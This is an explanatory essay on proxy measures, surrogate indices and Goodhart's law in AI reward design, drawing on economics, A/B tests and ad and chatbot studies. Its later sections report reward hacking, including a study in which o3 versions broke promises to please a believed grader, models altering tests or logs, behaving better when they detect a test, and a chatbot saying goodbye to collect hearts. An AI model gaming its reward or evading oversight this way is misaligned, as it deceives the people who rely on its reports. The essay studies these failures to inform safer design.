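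Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, compared these measures with the programme's long-run impact, meaning how much more people worked and earned than they would have without it. They could estimate the impact because 16 of the more than 600 centres had taken part in a randomised experiment. The early measures were only weakly related to long-run impact, and sometimes better early results went with smaller long-run gains. The same researchers reached the same conclusion in a later chapter, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011).

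One reason is that the measures counted how many trainees had jobs, not how many had jobs because of the training. Suppose an accountant who has just lost her job has an 80% chance of finding another without training and an 82% chance with it. For a school-leaver with no experience, the figures are 20% and 45%. Training would help the school-leaver far more, but a centre that wants its trainees to be in work will prefer the accountant, a practice economists call cream skimming.

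Heckman and colleagues found that cream skimming made little difference to the programme's efficiency. That makes sense if early employment has so little to do with impact, because centres that select people likely to find jobs get trainees who benefit about as much as anyone else. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the evidence and found that rewards of this kind mostly failed to increase the average impact of training, but did encourage cream skimming and strategic behaviour.

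Early employment was therefore a good surrogate in Riverside and a poor one in the national programme. Athey and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, so what people would have achieved anyway cancelled out, whereas the training centres got credit for it. The index also used 18 months of work history, and with only three months it was badly wrong even in Riverside. Finally, nobody in Riverside was trying to raise the index. A health coach rewarded for its users' predicted health would be in the same position as the centres, and if it could influence who signed up, it could increase its reward by attracting people who were already healthy.

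### Two hundred A/B tests at Netflix

Online companies run enough experiments to check a surrogate index many times. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions made after 14 days with results after 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The outcome was a daily measurement averaged over the 63 days, and the index was a weighted sum of the first 14 daily values.

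If Netflix had launched every version that did significantly better on the index, the 63-day results would have supported about 79% of those launches. Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions that the 63-day results supported, and none that did significantly worse over the 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the two methods agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of versions showed no significant effect after 63 days, so always predicting no effect would have been right 79% of the time. The true agreement must also be a little lower than 95%. The index showed no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases and agreed in at most 92.5%.

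Even so, the index could be worth using, because Netflix could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month ones and would need only about 1.5 times as many (1/0.65) to find the same number of improvements. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a newer measure that Netflix researchers learned from past experiments, checked on 123 A/B tests and then adopted.

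But two months is a short time, and more than a fifth of the outcome had already happened by the time of the index's prediction. A health coach's designers would be trying to use a different kind of signal to predict something years away.

### Choosing who gets a discount

Yang and colleagues used an index to learn a policy, which is closer to what an agent does than judging one change at a time. In August 2018, *The Boston Globe* cut the price for 806 of its roughly 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks. The 806 were chosen at random, with higher odds for subscribers who seemed likely to cancel. The researchers used six months of payments and reading habits to predict later revenue from each subscriber, then used those predictions to train a policy for choosing who should get a discount.

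They checked it once they had 18 months of actual revenue. A policy trained directly on early revenue did no better, as far as they could tell, than giving no discounts, because a discount costs money immediately and pays off only if it keeps someone who would have left. The policy trained on the index did better than giving no discounts, unless it used only the first month of data. The discount was still running during that month, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

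They also trained a policy on the actual 18-month revenue. It agreed with the index policy on 72% of subscribers and earned an estimated $8 more per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $5 less to $24 more. Using the index may therefore have cost the newspaper nothing or quite a lot, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little power to tell which. Yang and colleagues put the total benefit of this experiment and a second, larger one at $4–5 million over three years, but they projected that figure from the index itself.

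An index can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right policy, as long as it gets the direction right. If it predicts that a discount will gain $30 from a certain kind of subscriber and the true gain is $5, the newspaper should still offer the discount. With more options, the index has to rank the best one first for each person. It is reasonable to hope for that with one or six kinds of offer, but an agent that can say almost anything to a user has far more options, and the index will be badly wrong about the effects of some of them.

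### When early and late results disagree

Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for a change to help in the short run but harm in the long run, or the reverse. They agreed that this happens more often with pricing, games that push players to spend, and changes to the quality of what people see.

Facebook, for example, removed some of its ranking rules against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

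There may also be more reversals than have been recorded. Companies usually stop a test early when the results look bad, so they have few long-term results for such changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. One participant warned that a signal can fail once a team tries to raise it. Activity after 7 days may predict activity after 60, but a team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seventh day.

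The participants found that the early value of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on, and they distrusted elaborate indices that nobody could explain. They preferred to learn an index from past experiments, although few companies have enough long experiments to do so. Any company can use a few long experiments to check an index, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute" for them for that purpose.

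### An accurate predictor can be a poor surrogate

Machine learning can predict outcomes from much richer data, such as a scan or a whole conversation. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors could record an ECG before and after a treatment, run the model on both, and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. Regulators have already accepted a related tool that uses AI to read liver samples in drug trials.

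For this to work, the model must be accurate, and the treatment must also change the patient's risk in a way that shows up in the ECG and that the model has learned to recognise. A drug could protect the heart without affecting the ECG, or change the ECG without protecting the heart, and the model might still be just as accurate on untreated patients. An AI model that automates an existing measurement is safer, because the measurement already contains the necessary information.

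The same thing can happen with a tutor. The best predictor of whether a pupil will speak Spanish in two years might be whether she has Spanish-speaking relatives. A model that used this could be very accurate even if its predictions hardly changed with what the tutor did.

Dean and colleagues suggest correcting the model's estimates with a small number of real outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 15% of treated patients will develop heart failure. Doctors follow up a random sample of these patients and find a rate 3 percentage points higher than the model predicted for that sample. The corrected estimate is 18%. The sample can be much smaller than a full trial if the model's errors don't vary much, but researchers still have to wait for those patients' outcomes.

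Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, change what the model learns. Instead of a formula that predicts the outcome, they look for one on which the treatment has the same effect as it has on the outcome, for each kind of person. In symbols, they choose f to make

average of (effect on T for people like x − effect on f(S) for people like x)²

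as small as possible. Matching only the average effect would be too easy. If a tutor raises exam results by 10 marks and the share of lasting speakers by 5 points, half the exam mark matches perfectly, but so would any other signal the tutor changes, with a suitable multiplier. A formula that also has to match the effects on beginners and advanced pupils separately is less likely to fit by accident.

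In simulations and in data from a real experiment, the new method predicted effects better than established ones. But it relies on assumptions much like those behind the surrogate index, and Margueritte and colleagues show that no ideal formula exists if the treatment also affects the outcome directly. A learned surrogate therefore needs testing like any other. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) shows how to do this with data from many trials.

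### Rewards for wellbeing

People now ask chatbots for advice about relationships, habits and difficult decisions, where the results may take weeks or years to appear. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers rarely measure those results and instead train models on plentiful, immediate signals, such as which answer a rater prefers or whether a user keeps talking. Their example is a user who repeatedly asks whether a vague message from a love interest is a good sign. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right, but hearing it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. Ratings of single answers would not reveal this effect.

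They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, and they describe three kinds of signal for training it. The easiest to obtain is a score for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. A harder one to obtain is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which is a surrogate index under another name. The hardest is to wait, ask people how things went, and train on comparisons between whole conversations that left people with more regret and those that left them with less.

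Critics may object that follow-up questions produce noisy data and invade privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose to ask only volunteers, and to ask them few questions. They add that training on engagement also affects people's lives, without anyone checking how.

Designers can use a predicted outcome without letting it replace the real one. Let Φ be the current prediction of how well things will turn out. A method called potential-based shaping adds to each reward the extra amount

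d × Φ(after the action) − Φ(before the action)

where d is the number that shrinks later rewards. The agent then gets feedback straight away whenever the prediction improves. Over a whole course of advice, each later prediction enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If designers set Φ to zero at the end, all that remains is minus the prediction from before the agent did anything, which it can't change. The extra rewards therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best, even if the predictions are poor.

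This guarantee holds only if the real outcome eventually arrives and counts towards the reward. If designers reward the agent for the prediction alone, the best policy is the one that produces the highest predictions, whether or not they come true.

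## What strong optimisation does to a tested signal

A signal that has passed a test can still fail once an agent tries to raise it, whether it is sleep, sales or a surrogate index that matched long-term results in the past. The tests cover changes that people made mostly for other reasons, whereas training picks changes because they raise the signal. For example, the sleep coach's five experiments gave a trial-level R² of 0.8. A training run might try a million small changes to the coach's advice and keep the ones after which users slept longest. Even if all million came from the same population as the five changes tested, the ones it kept would not be typical of that population.

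### Four ways a measure stops working

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Medical example |
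|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores contain the luckiest errors | A clinic enrols people after an unusually high blood pressure reading, and the next reading is lower without treatment |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur under conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Fluoride greatly raised bone density but could make bone brittle |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure by a route that doesn't lead to the goal | Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, which does little to prevent heart attacks |
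| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A clinic paid for lower blood pressure lets patients rest only before the second reading |

The regressional kind affects every imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes it as the easiest to overcome. Anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the best scores to allow for them. The extremal kind is harder to foresee because the measure may work well over the whole observed range and then fail abruptly beyond it.

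### Choosing the best score

Suppose a company tries many changes to its sleep coach. T is a change's true effect on wellbeing, and S is its score:

S = T + E

T and the error E are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. E includes random measurement error, which a larger experiment would reduce, and real gains in sleep that do nothing for wellbeing, which would remain in a larger experiment.

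If T and E are both normally distributed, a change that scores s has an average true effect of

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) × s = s/2

so the company gets half of what the score promises. The best of 1,000 changes will score about 4.6 on average and deliver 2.3. The best of a million will score about 6.9 and deliver 3.4. Searching harder still pays, and the company's only mistake would be to believe the scores.

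The result is very different if the errors have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution. In the last column of the table, E follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep its variance at 1.

| Score of the chosen change | Average true effect, normal errors | Average true effect, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
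| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true effect of 5 and an error of 5, because two values of 5 are far more likely than one of 10 and one of 0. With heavy-tailed errors, an error close to 10 is much more likely than a true effect of 5, so nearly the whole score is error.

R² is 0.5 in both cases, and the columns barely differ for scores of 2 or 3. A company whose past changes all scored in that range would have little chance of telling which column applied to it.

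*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. When errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true effects, stricter selection eventually brings the average true effect back to what random choice would give. When errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true effects have no upper limit, the average true effect keeps growing as selection gets stricter.

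They also examine a common safeguard in training on human ratings, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. For example, if one answer in 10,000 gets a mistaken score of a million, it adds 100 to the average reward while the model remains almost identical to the original.

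Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. But they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, since many real-world quantities do. Sales, views and likes are obvious candidates, because a few items often get most of the total. A cap on the reward, like the one on the Oralytics brushing score, prevents this particular failure.

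If the errors are independent of the outcome, selection at worst gains the company nothing. Harm requires a connection between the error and the outcome, as with the sleeping pills. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal and add a benign case, in which optimisation remains useful.

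### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true outcome can rise at first and fall later, even without random error. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The expected reward is then the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward, so each reward function corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction of steepest improvement. If the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, training on the proxy usually improves the true reward at first.

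But a policy can't do more of everything, so training eventually reaches a limit and has to move along it. Suppose a fitness coach plans x hours of walking and y hours of hill training for a user who has nine hours a week. The user's true benefit is x + 3y, but her step counter gives a reward of 2x + y. The directions in which benefit and reward increase fastest are 45 degrees apart.

| | Walking | Hill training | Reward from steps | True benefit |
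|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Her time runs out | 6 hours | 3 hours | 15 | 15 |
| End of training | 9 hours | 0 hours | 18 | 9 |

At first the coach adds two hours of walking for every hour of hills, and the user benefits from both. Once her nine hours are full, the coach can raise her step count only by replacing hill training with walking. Each hour it swaps adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 2 from her benefit.

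If the company had tested steps by making small random changes to both kinds of exercise, equally likely in every direction, the trial-level R² would have been the squared cosine of the angle, or 0.5. Steps would have looked like a decent signal, because higher steps went with higher benefit. That result would have been correct under the test's conditions, but training moved the coach out of them. Once her time runs out, every change that raises the reward lowers her benefit.

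Karwowski and colleagues simulated many small environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This happened less often when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small.

They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops as soon as the gain in the proxy per unit of distance falls below

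sin(θ) × the length of the proxy's arrow

For the fitness coach, the arrow's length is √5, or about 2.24, and θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.58. The gain is 2.24 while the user has spare time and 0.71 once she has to swap one exercise for the other. Training therefore stops at six hours of walking and three of hills, before her benefit starts to fall.

The rule prevented every such drop in the simulations, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops training early enough to prevent a drop under every possible true reward within the angle θ. For example, if the user's benefit had been 3x + y, training past the stopping point would have raised it from 21 to 27. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small, and estimating θ well requires some measurements of the true outcome.

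Economists had already used such an angle to study bonus pay. In work from 2000 and 2002, George Baker used the cosine of the angle between a worker's effects on a performance measure and on what the employer wants to quantify how distorted the measure is. In a standard model, if the worker doesn't mind risk, the fraction of a perfect measure's surplus that the best possible bonus can achieve equals the square of this cosine.

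Suppose a teacher can put effort into conversation practice or exam drills, and an effort of a on either task costs a²/2. Both raise marks equally, but only conversation practice helps the pupils. The angle between the measure and the real benefit is then 45 degrees, so the best bonus, half a point per mark, achieves half of the ideal surplus. A full point per mark would double the effort on both tasks, and the total cost of that effort would cancel the entire benefit. A distorted measure therefore calls for a weaker incentive. Drills take up pupils' time even when the tutor is an AI that doesn't get tired.

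### Rewarding a step on the way

Designers often reward useful steps toward a goal because the goal is reached too rarely to learn from. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a small reward of this kind can lead to the worst possible policy.

The example has three states. In the first, the agent earns nothing and usually waits a long time before it can leave. It then reaches an instrumental state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move to the goal, which is worth M points and sends it back to the first state. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, losing 1 point at every step.

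Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round then earns 99 points in 102 steps, or slightly less than 1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of +1 instead of −1, which is only a hundredth of the goal's reward, a full round earns 101 points in 102 steps. That is still slightly less than 1 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns exactly 1, so an agent that maximises this reward stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

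The theorem concerns rewards that mix what a state is worth in itself with what it leads to. Apart from its scale and starting point, the mistaken reward has the form

(1 − b) × r + b × V

where r is the true reward, V is the value of the future rewards a state leads to, and b is the share of the mixture that comes from V. However small b is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the agent gets trapped if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

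This can happen in the example because the agent can't reach the goal often and can easily remain in a state that is unpleasant but leads to the goal. Both conditions also hold in a job search. An assistant that received a small reward for every interview might keep its user applying to firms that interview many people and hire few. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example, although they expect similar problems in more realistic settings.

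They trace the mistake to how people choose. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy, but a reward learned from that choice could make eating vegetables the goal. Designers of grounded rewards can make the same mistake directly, since they often choose heart rate or exam marks for what these lead to. Giving an agent a surrogate index as its reward every month would come close to rewarding V itself. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because an agent gains nothing from it by staying where it is.

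### Finding the errors before training does

Reward training for language models often balances a high score against staying close to the original model. The best balance is a model that gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the output's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

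The effect of a scoring error therefore grows rapidly as the penalty weakens. Before rescaling, overrating an output by 2 points multiplies its probability by about 7 when λ is 1, 55 when λ is 0.5 and 22,000 when λ is 0.2. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

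They also prove that averaging several reward models closes the gap if the models' errors cancel out, but averaging does not remove errors they share. Averaging the readings from three fitness watches wouldn't help a cyclist if all three failed to register cycling.

A team could look for errors in advance by having experts check some of the model's outputs, but the usual sample of typical outputs can miss the ones that matter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that occasionally produces a bad output which an automatic judge overrates. Suppose good outputs have a true score of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives bad ones +1. If the original model produces a bad output once in a thousand times, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Yet with λ at 0.1, training on the judge's scores would make about 96% of outputs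 bad.

Their alternative, envelope sampling, is meant to find outputs that could become common if the team trained the model on any reward reasonably close to the judge's. In one version, the team trains a model on the uncorrected judge, then samples its outputs and keeps a larger share of the rare ones. Experts label the kept outputs, and the team uses the labels to correct the judge and starts training again from the original model.

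Envelope sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs and each label corrects the score of only one output. According to the theorem, about 1,500 labels chosen by envelope sampling would find all 100 with 95% probability. With 70,000 labels on typical outputs instead, more than 70% of the trained model's outputs would probably still be bad.

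In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, envelope samples reduced reward hacking but typical samples didn't. The method assumes that the true reward isn't too far from the judge's, and Dandapanthula and colleagues say people usually can't verify this assumption.

The sleep coach's designers could borrow the idea by training a test version hard on sleep duration and looking at what it recommends. If pills are an easy way to increase sleep duration, it will probably recommend them. But checking the effect on wellbeing is harder than checking a clinical note, because people have to follow the advice first. Doctors would need to rule out dangerous recommendations before any trial, which would bring back some of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

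### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Training can exploit a flawed signal even when the agent does not understand how the signal works. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training on it produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their findings might not hold for more capable models.

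By July 2026 there was evidence that reinforcement learning can make models act on what they believe their grader will reward. This is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets up cases where the grader and developers disagree.

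One experiment used two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training. One copy of each version was trained on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on invented documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a coding task.

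| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend varied in strength. In a separate comparison, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of a model trained to cheat on tests by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

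These results may not apply to released products, which go through safety training. The invented documents also made three of the four copies less likely to break a promise, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often.

A heart-rate reward does not depend on a grader's opinion, but some process still turns the watch's readings into a score. A model that had learned to work out what earns points might work out what that process rewards too. It might also behave better whenever it recognised a test. Random audits among ordinary users would partly address this, provided that the agent cannot tell which users are being audited.

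### Changing the reading

An agent can raise its reward by changing what the device measures or by interfering with the measurement. Ivabradine does the first, because it slows the heart and the watch correctly records the lower rate. But if a coach persuades a user to wear her watch only in bed, her recorded average heart rate falls without any change in her heart. An agent with access to a step tracker's records could add steps that nobody took.

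Manheim and Garrabrant call the second kind "metric manipulation" and give the example of a teacher who changes grades. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish four levels of reward hacking. At the first level, a model exploits superficial features such as length or flattery, as developers have already seen in chatbots. At the second it uses shortcuts such as made-up reasoning, at the third it exploits a judge's weaknesses, and at the fourth it alters tests, logs or the channels through which people observe it.

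The two problems need different checks. A second device that the agent can't influence will reveal false readings, because the two devices will disagree. It won't reveal a problem with ivabradine, because both devices will correctly show a slower pulse. Finding that problem requires measuring the true outcome. Resting before a blood pressure reading is an intermediate case, because two cuffs would agree but the reading would no longer represent an ordinary day.

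Interference also makes the tails of the error much heavier. Nobody can walk a million steps in a day, but a database may accept that number. If an agent can edit its own records, the highest score will almost certainly come from an edit. A cap would reduce the false gain, but a faked maximum would still beat most genuine results, so designers also have to prevent the agent from changing the records.

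### When moderate optimisation helps

Optimising an imperfect signal often works well. Drug companies have long looked for drugs that lower blood pressure, and the established drugs also prevent strokes. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward did not fall in about four fifths of the experiments. Even a company that gets only half of what its scores predict does better than it would by choosing at random.

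These successes depend on conditions that a designer can at least examine. The changes the agent can still make must mostly move the signal and the outcome in the same direction, as they did while the fitness coach's user had time to spare. Large errors must be rarer than large real benefits. The new policy should stay close to policies researchers have tested, and the agent must be unable to alter its records. Blood pressure drugs meet these conditions fairly well, partly because companies choose among a limited number of candidates and then test them for safety.

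In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance when optimisation will start to do harm. To know how heavy the tails of the error are, developers would need an exact description of what people want, and they don't have one. Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it.

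Unknown tails aren't necessarily heavy, and the argument is weaker for a narrow agent whose true outcome people can measure. The sleep coach's designers can save a version at each stage of training and test each version's effect on wellbeing three months later. If the fifth version improves sleep but not wellbeing, they can go back to the fourth. If a health coach's benefits take five years to appear, its designers can't run this check in time, so they would have to stop training earlier and possibly give up some real benefit.

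## Language models trained on clicks, reactions and sales

Companies have trained models on clicks, emoji reactions and ratings from real users, and researchers have trained others on simulated sales and votes. Most reported how much the signal rose, but few measured the outcome it was supposed to represent.

| What the system produced | Signal | What the signal stands for | Users | Did anyone measure that outcome? |
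|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for Facebook ads | Clicks | Purchases | Real | No |
| A ranking of ads on Pinterest | Predicted revenue, clicks and purchases | Value to Pinterest, advertisers and users | Real | Partly |
| Replies from Meta's chatbot | Heart reactions | Satisfied users who come back | Real | No |
| Replies from ChatGPT | Thumbs up and down, among other signals | Good answers and advice | Real | Not systematically |
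| Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts | An audience's choices | Messages that persuade honestly | Simulated | Honesty only |
| Decisions for a vending machine business | Bank balance | A well-run business | Simulated | Conduct only |
| Code in the Cursor editor | Suggestions accepted, edits kept | Useful code | Real | Partly |

Pinterest's system is useful here, though it isn't a language model, because the company compared several rewards. The vending machine agents were only instructed to make money, and nobody trained them on the balance.

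### Clicks on Facebook ads

When an advertiser types an ad into Facebook's ad manager, a language model suggests other ways to word it. The advertiser chooses up to five versions, and Facebook shows them to users. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, trained a model called AdLlama to write versions that more people click on.

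Many advertisers had already tried several wordings of an ad with the same image and target audience. Meta used these old ads to make about 7 million pairs of wordings in which one had a higher click rate than the other. A reward model learned to predict which wording had done better. It was right on only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning then trained the ad-writing model to get high scores from the reward model, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the original model.

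From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. Over the ten weeks, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% of the times an ad appeared. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval for this increase of about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked its wording.

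In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for the true goal, purchases. They trained on clicks because purchases are too rare and the data on them too noisy. But they don't report purchases in the test results either, although a test with 640,000 ad versions might have been large enough to detect a change.

The AdLlama paper nevertheless describes the extra clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. This is true only if people who click on the new wording are almost as likely to buy as those who clicked before. Suppose 1,000 clicks used to bring 50 purchases. If AdLlama brings 1,067 clicks but only 4.6% of them lead to a purchase, the advertiser makes 49 sales. An ad that promised slightly too much could have this effect. Advertisers had to approve every version, which probably kept out the worst exaggerations, but the study didn't measure the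 ads' accuracy.

When Meta trained its model for too long, the scores from its click-based reward model kept rising, but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop and which version to use, the researchers compared these scores with those of another reward model trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small number of ads.

### Five rewards for ranking ads on Pinterest

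Pinterest did measure purchases. It ranks ads with a formula that adds up several predictions, such as the revenue from an ad and the chance that a user will click on it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a system to choose the weights in this formula for each request, replacing hand-set weights. They tested five rewards on live users, three of them across all kinds of ad campaign.

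| Reward | Revenue | Clicks per ad shown | Clicks over 30 seconds per ad shown | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks, with the same weights for every campaign | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue and other goals, with weights chosen for each type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The changes are relative to the weights set by hand.

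The revenue reward increased revenue very slightly, but users clicked less, left the advertisers' sites sooner and bought less. A company that looked only at revenue would have seen a small success. The test can't show whether revenue would later have fallen as advertisers noticed that their ads were selling less. The reward counted only immediate results, so the training didn't account for such delayed effects.

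With the reward for revenue and clicks, clicks rose by 11% while the conversion rate fell by about 1%. The paper doesn't define the conversion rate, so the effect on purchases is unclear. If the rate is per ad shown, people bought less even though they clicked more, which would make clicks a misleading proxy for purchases. If it is per click, total purchases rose by about 9%.

The two remaining rewards adjusted the goals for particular campaigns. In campaigns meant to produce conversions, a reward that included clicks raised the click rate by 10.11% and lowered the conversion rate by 1.09%. When the researchers replaced clicks with conversions in the part of the reward that represented users, clicks still rose by 8.28% and the conversion rate rose by 0.28%. These differences are small and the paper gives no margin of error, but they suggest that Pinterest could reward what advertisers wanted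 and keep most of the extra clicks.

The reward with weights chosen for each type of campaign did best overall. It increased clicks, long clicks and conversions, with no significant change in revenue. Nobody asked users whether they were happy with their purchases.

The reward also used the estimated probability that each user would buy, rather than actual purchases, so the system was training on something like a surrogate index. Pinterest needed live tests that counted conversions to tell that this worked.

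### Hearts for a chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these "Love" reactions as a reward. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, using a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, Meta's language model. All three were trained with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned real users to one of the three and recorded at least a million prompts for each version.

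| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 1,000 replies, roughly | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the strongest weight, hearts rose by 28%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may send many.

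The helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, or 16%. The score comes from another reward model, trained on experts' comparisons of answers, and has an arbitrary zero point, so the percentage is hard to interpret. Under the usual model for such scores, a drop of 0.25 points means that experts would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not severe loss.

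The model learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's hello by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

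Meta had chosen hearts partly because they seemed to predict whether people would keep using the chatbot. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. The analysis adjusted for a few differences between users, such as how many prompts they had sent. But it compared people who happened to give more hearts with people who gave fewer, so the result is an individual-level association. Someone who already likes chatbots may give more hearts and also come back, whatever the replies are like.

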